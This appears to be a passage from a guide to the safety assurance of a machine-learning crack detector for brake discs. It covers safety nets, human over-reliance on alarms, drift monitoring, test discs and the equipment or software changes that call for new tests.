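
The decision basis matters much less if engineers can **check every possible input**. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. A table already gives the correct advice for each situation, but the tables for full systems are too large for current aircraft computers, so a neural network learns most of the table. The engineers then run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a smaller table, the safety net, which overrides the network when those inputs occur.

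In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Its advice is guaranteed to match the original at every point in the table, but not at values between those points, and it repeats any errors the table contains.

A safety net cannot work for photographs of brake discs, because no table lists the correct verdict for every possible photograph. It could suit a detector that reads a few sensors in coarse steps, if engineers already know the correct verdict for each combination of readings. But if the full table fits in memory, they can use it instead of the network.

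**The factory could use the detector only as advice.** Inspectors would examine every disc and treat an alarm as a reason to look again. This is safe only if they examine the unflagged discs as carefully as before. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, and Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to allow for this when they set the requirements. The factory can measure the effect by planting cracked discs that the detector does not flag. If inspectors find 90% of them without the detector but 70% when they can see its output, the detector has made them worse at finding the cracks it misses.

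One option is to use a simpler detector, but its inputs have to be simple as well as its formula. The KDE detector had a simple formula and still responded to wood grain. With simpler inputs, software could measure the position and diameter of each bolt hole and flag any outside the permitted range. An engineer can see exactly what raises such an alarm. This check would find missing and misplaced holes but not cracks, so the factory would still need another way to find cracks.

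### Conditions attached to release

An approval should specify what the factory will monitor, what result will trigger action and who has the authority to stop the line. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers track changes in inputs and outputs instead. The factory has the same problem because nobody knows which unflagged discs are cracked.

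Software can check that each input photograph is within the permitted range and compare averages over days and months. Hodge and colleagues recommend watching for both sudden and slow changes. A lamp that dims over a year, for example, might never cause a noticeable change from one day to the next.

The anomaly scores need both upper and lower limits. With 4,000 discs a day and a false alarm rate of 1%, the factory expects about 40 alarms a day. If alarms were independent, fewer than 20 or more than 60 would be very unlikely by chance. A drop is the more dangerous sign, as in the resizing experiment, and is easier to mistake for an improvement because it looks like fewer false alarms. The average score of unflagged discs can reveal such a change before the number of alarms does.

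Each week, the team can also compute attributions for a sample of alarms and record how much of each score comes from fine noise and how much from the marked crack. A rising share from noise would be a reason to repeat the single-factor tests. The team should also repeat the removal test on recent images, because explanations became less faithful over time in the study of payment transactions.

None of these measurements shows how many cracked discs the detector misses. To check for misses, the factory can run a fixed set of cracked discs past the camera twice a day. If the detector fails to flag one, the factory holds every disc made since the last successful check, about 2,000 at most. This check is good for detecting a broken lamp or a changed setting, but it provides little information about the miss rate for new cracks because it reuses the same few discs.

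The ring test and customer returns supply new cases. If the detector's miss rate is 1%, it will pass about one cracked disc a year, and the ring test will catch about half of those. The chance of the ring test catching three or more in a year would then be only about 1.4%, so the factory could agree in advance to suspend the approval if that happens. Engineers should investigate even one missed disc, since whatever caused the miss may affect others.

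### Which changes require new tests

The safety case applies to a particular combination of equipment, software and product. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer-screening system, whose safety case must name the permitted types and configurations of X-ray device because performance can differ between them. The brake disc approval could list these triggers:

| Change | What might go wrong | What to repeat |
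|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens or lamp | Different noise or brightness shifts every score | Threshold check, known failure cases, single-factor tests |
| Resizing or compression software | Hairline cracks or background noise disappear | The same tests, with old and new software on the same original photographs |
| Retrained or repaired model | Both the scores and the reasons for them change | All tests, including faithfulness tests, with unseen cases for the final one |
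| Threshold alone | More misses or more false alarms | Both error rates, for each type of crack |
| New disc model or supplier | New normal features and new kinds of crack | The requirements, then all tests |
| Ring test changed or removed | The detector has to catch more of the cracks itself | The calculation of the permitted miss rate |

If the factory changes cameras, it may need to photograph the cracked discs again, so it should keep the discs as well as the image files. It should also run the old and new cameras together for a while and compare the two sets of anomaly scores disc by disc.

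Hodge and colleagues add that a lasting shift in the data can require retraining and an updated safety case. Until the tests are complete, the factory should go back to its previous inspection or hold the discs. It needs to plan for this before deploying the detector, because it cannot easily switch the detector off if it has dismissed its inspectors.

A supplier may update a closed product remotely without telling the factory. The purchase contract should forbid updates without notice, and the factory can check for them by submitting the same saved image files every day. An unchanged detector should give each file the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a score changes by more than that, the factory should stop relying on the detector until the supplier explains the change and the team has repeated the relevant tests.
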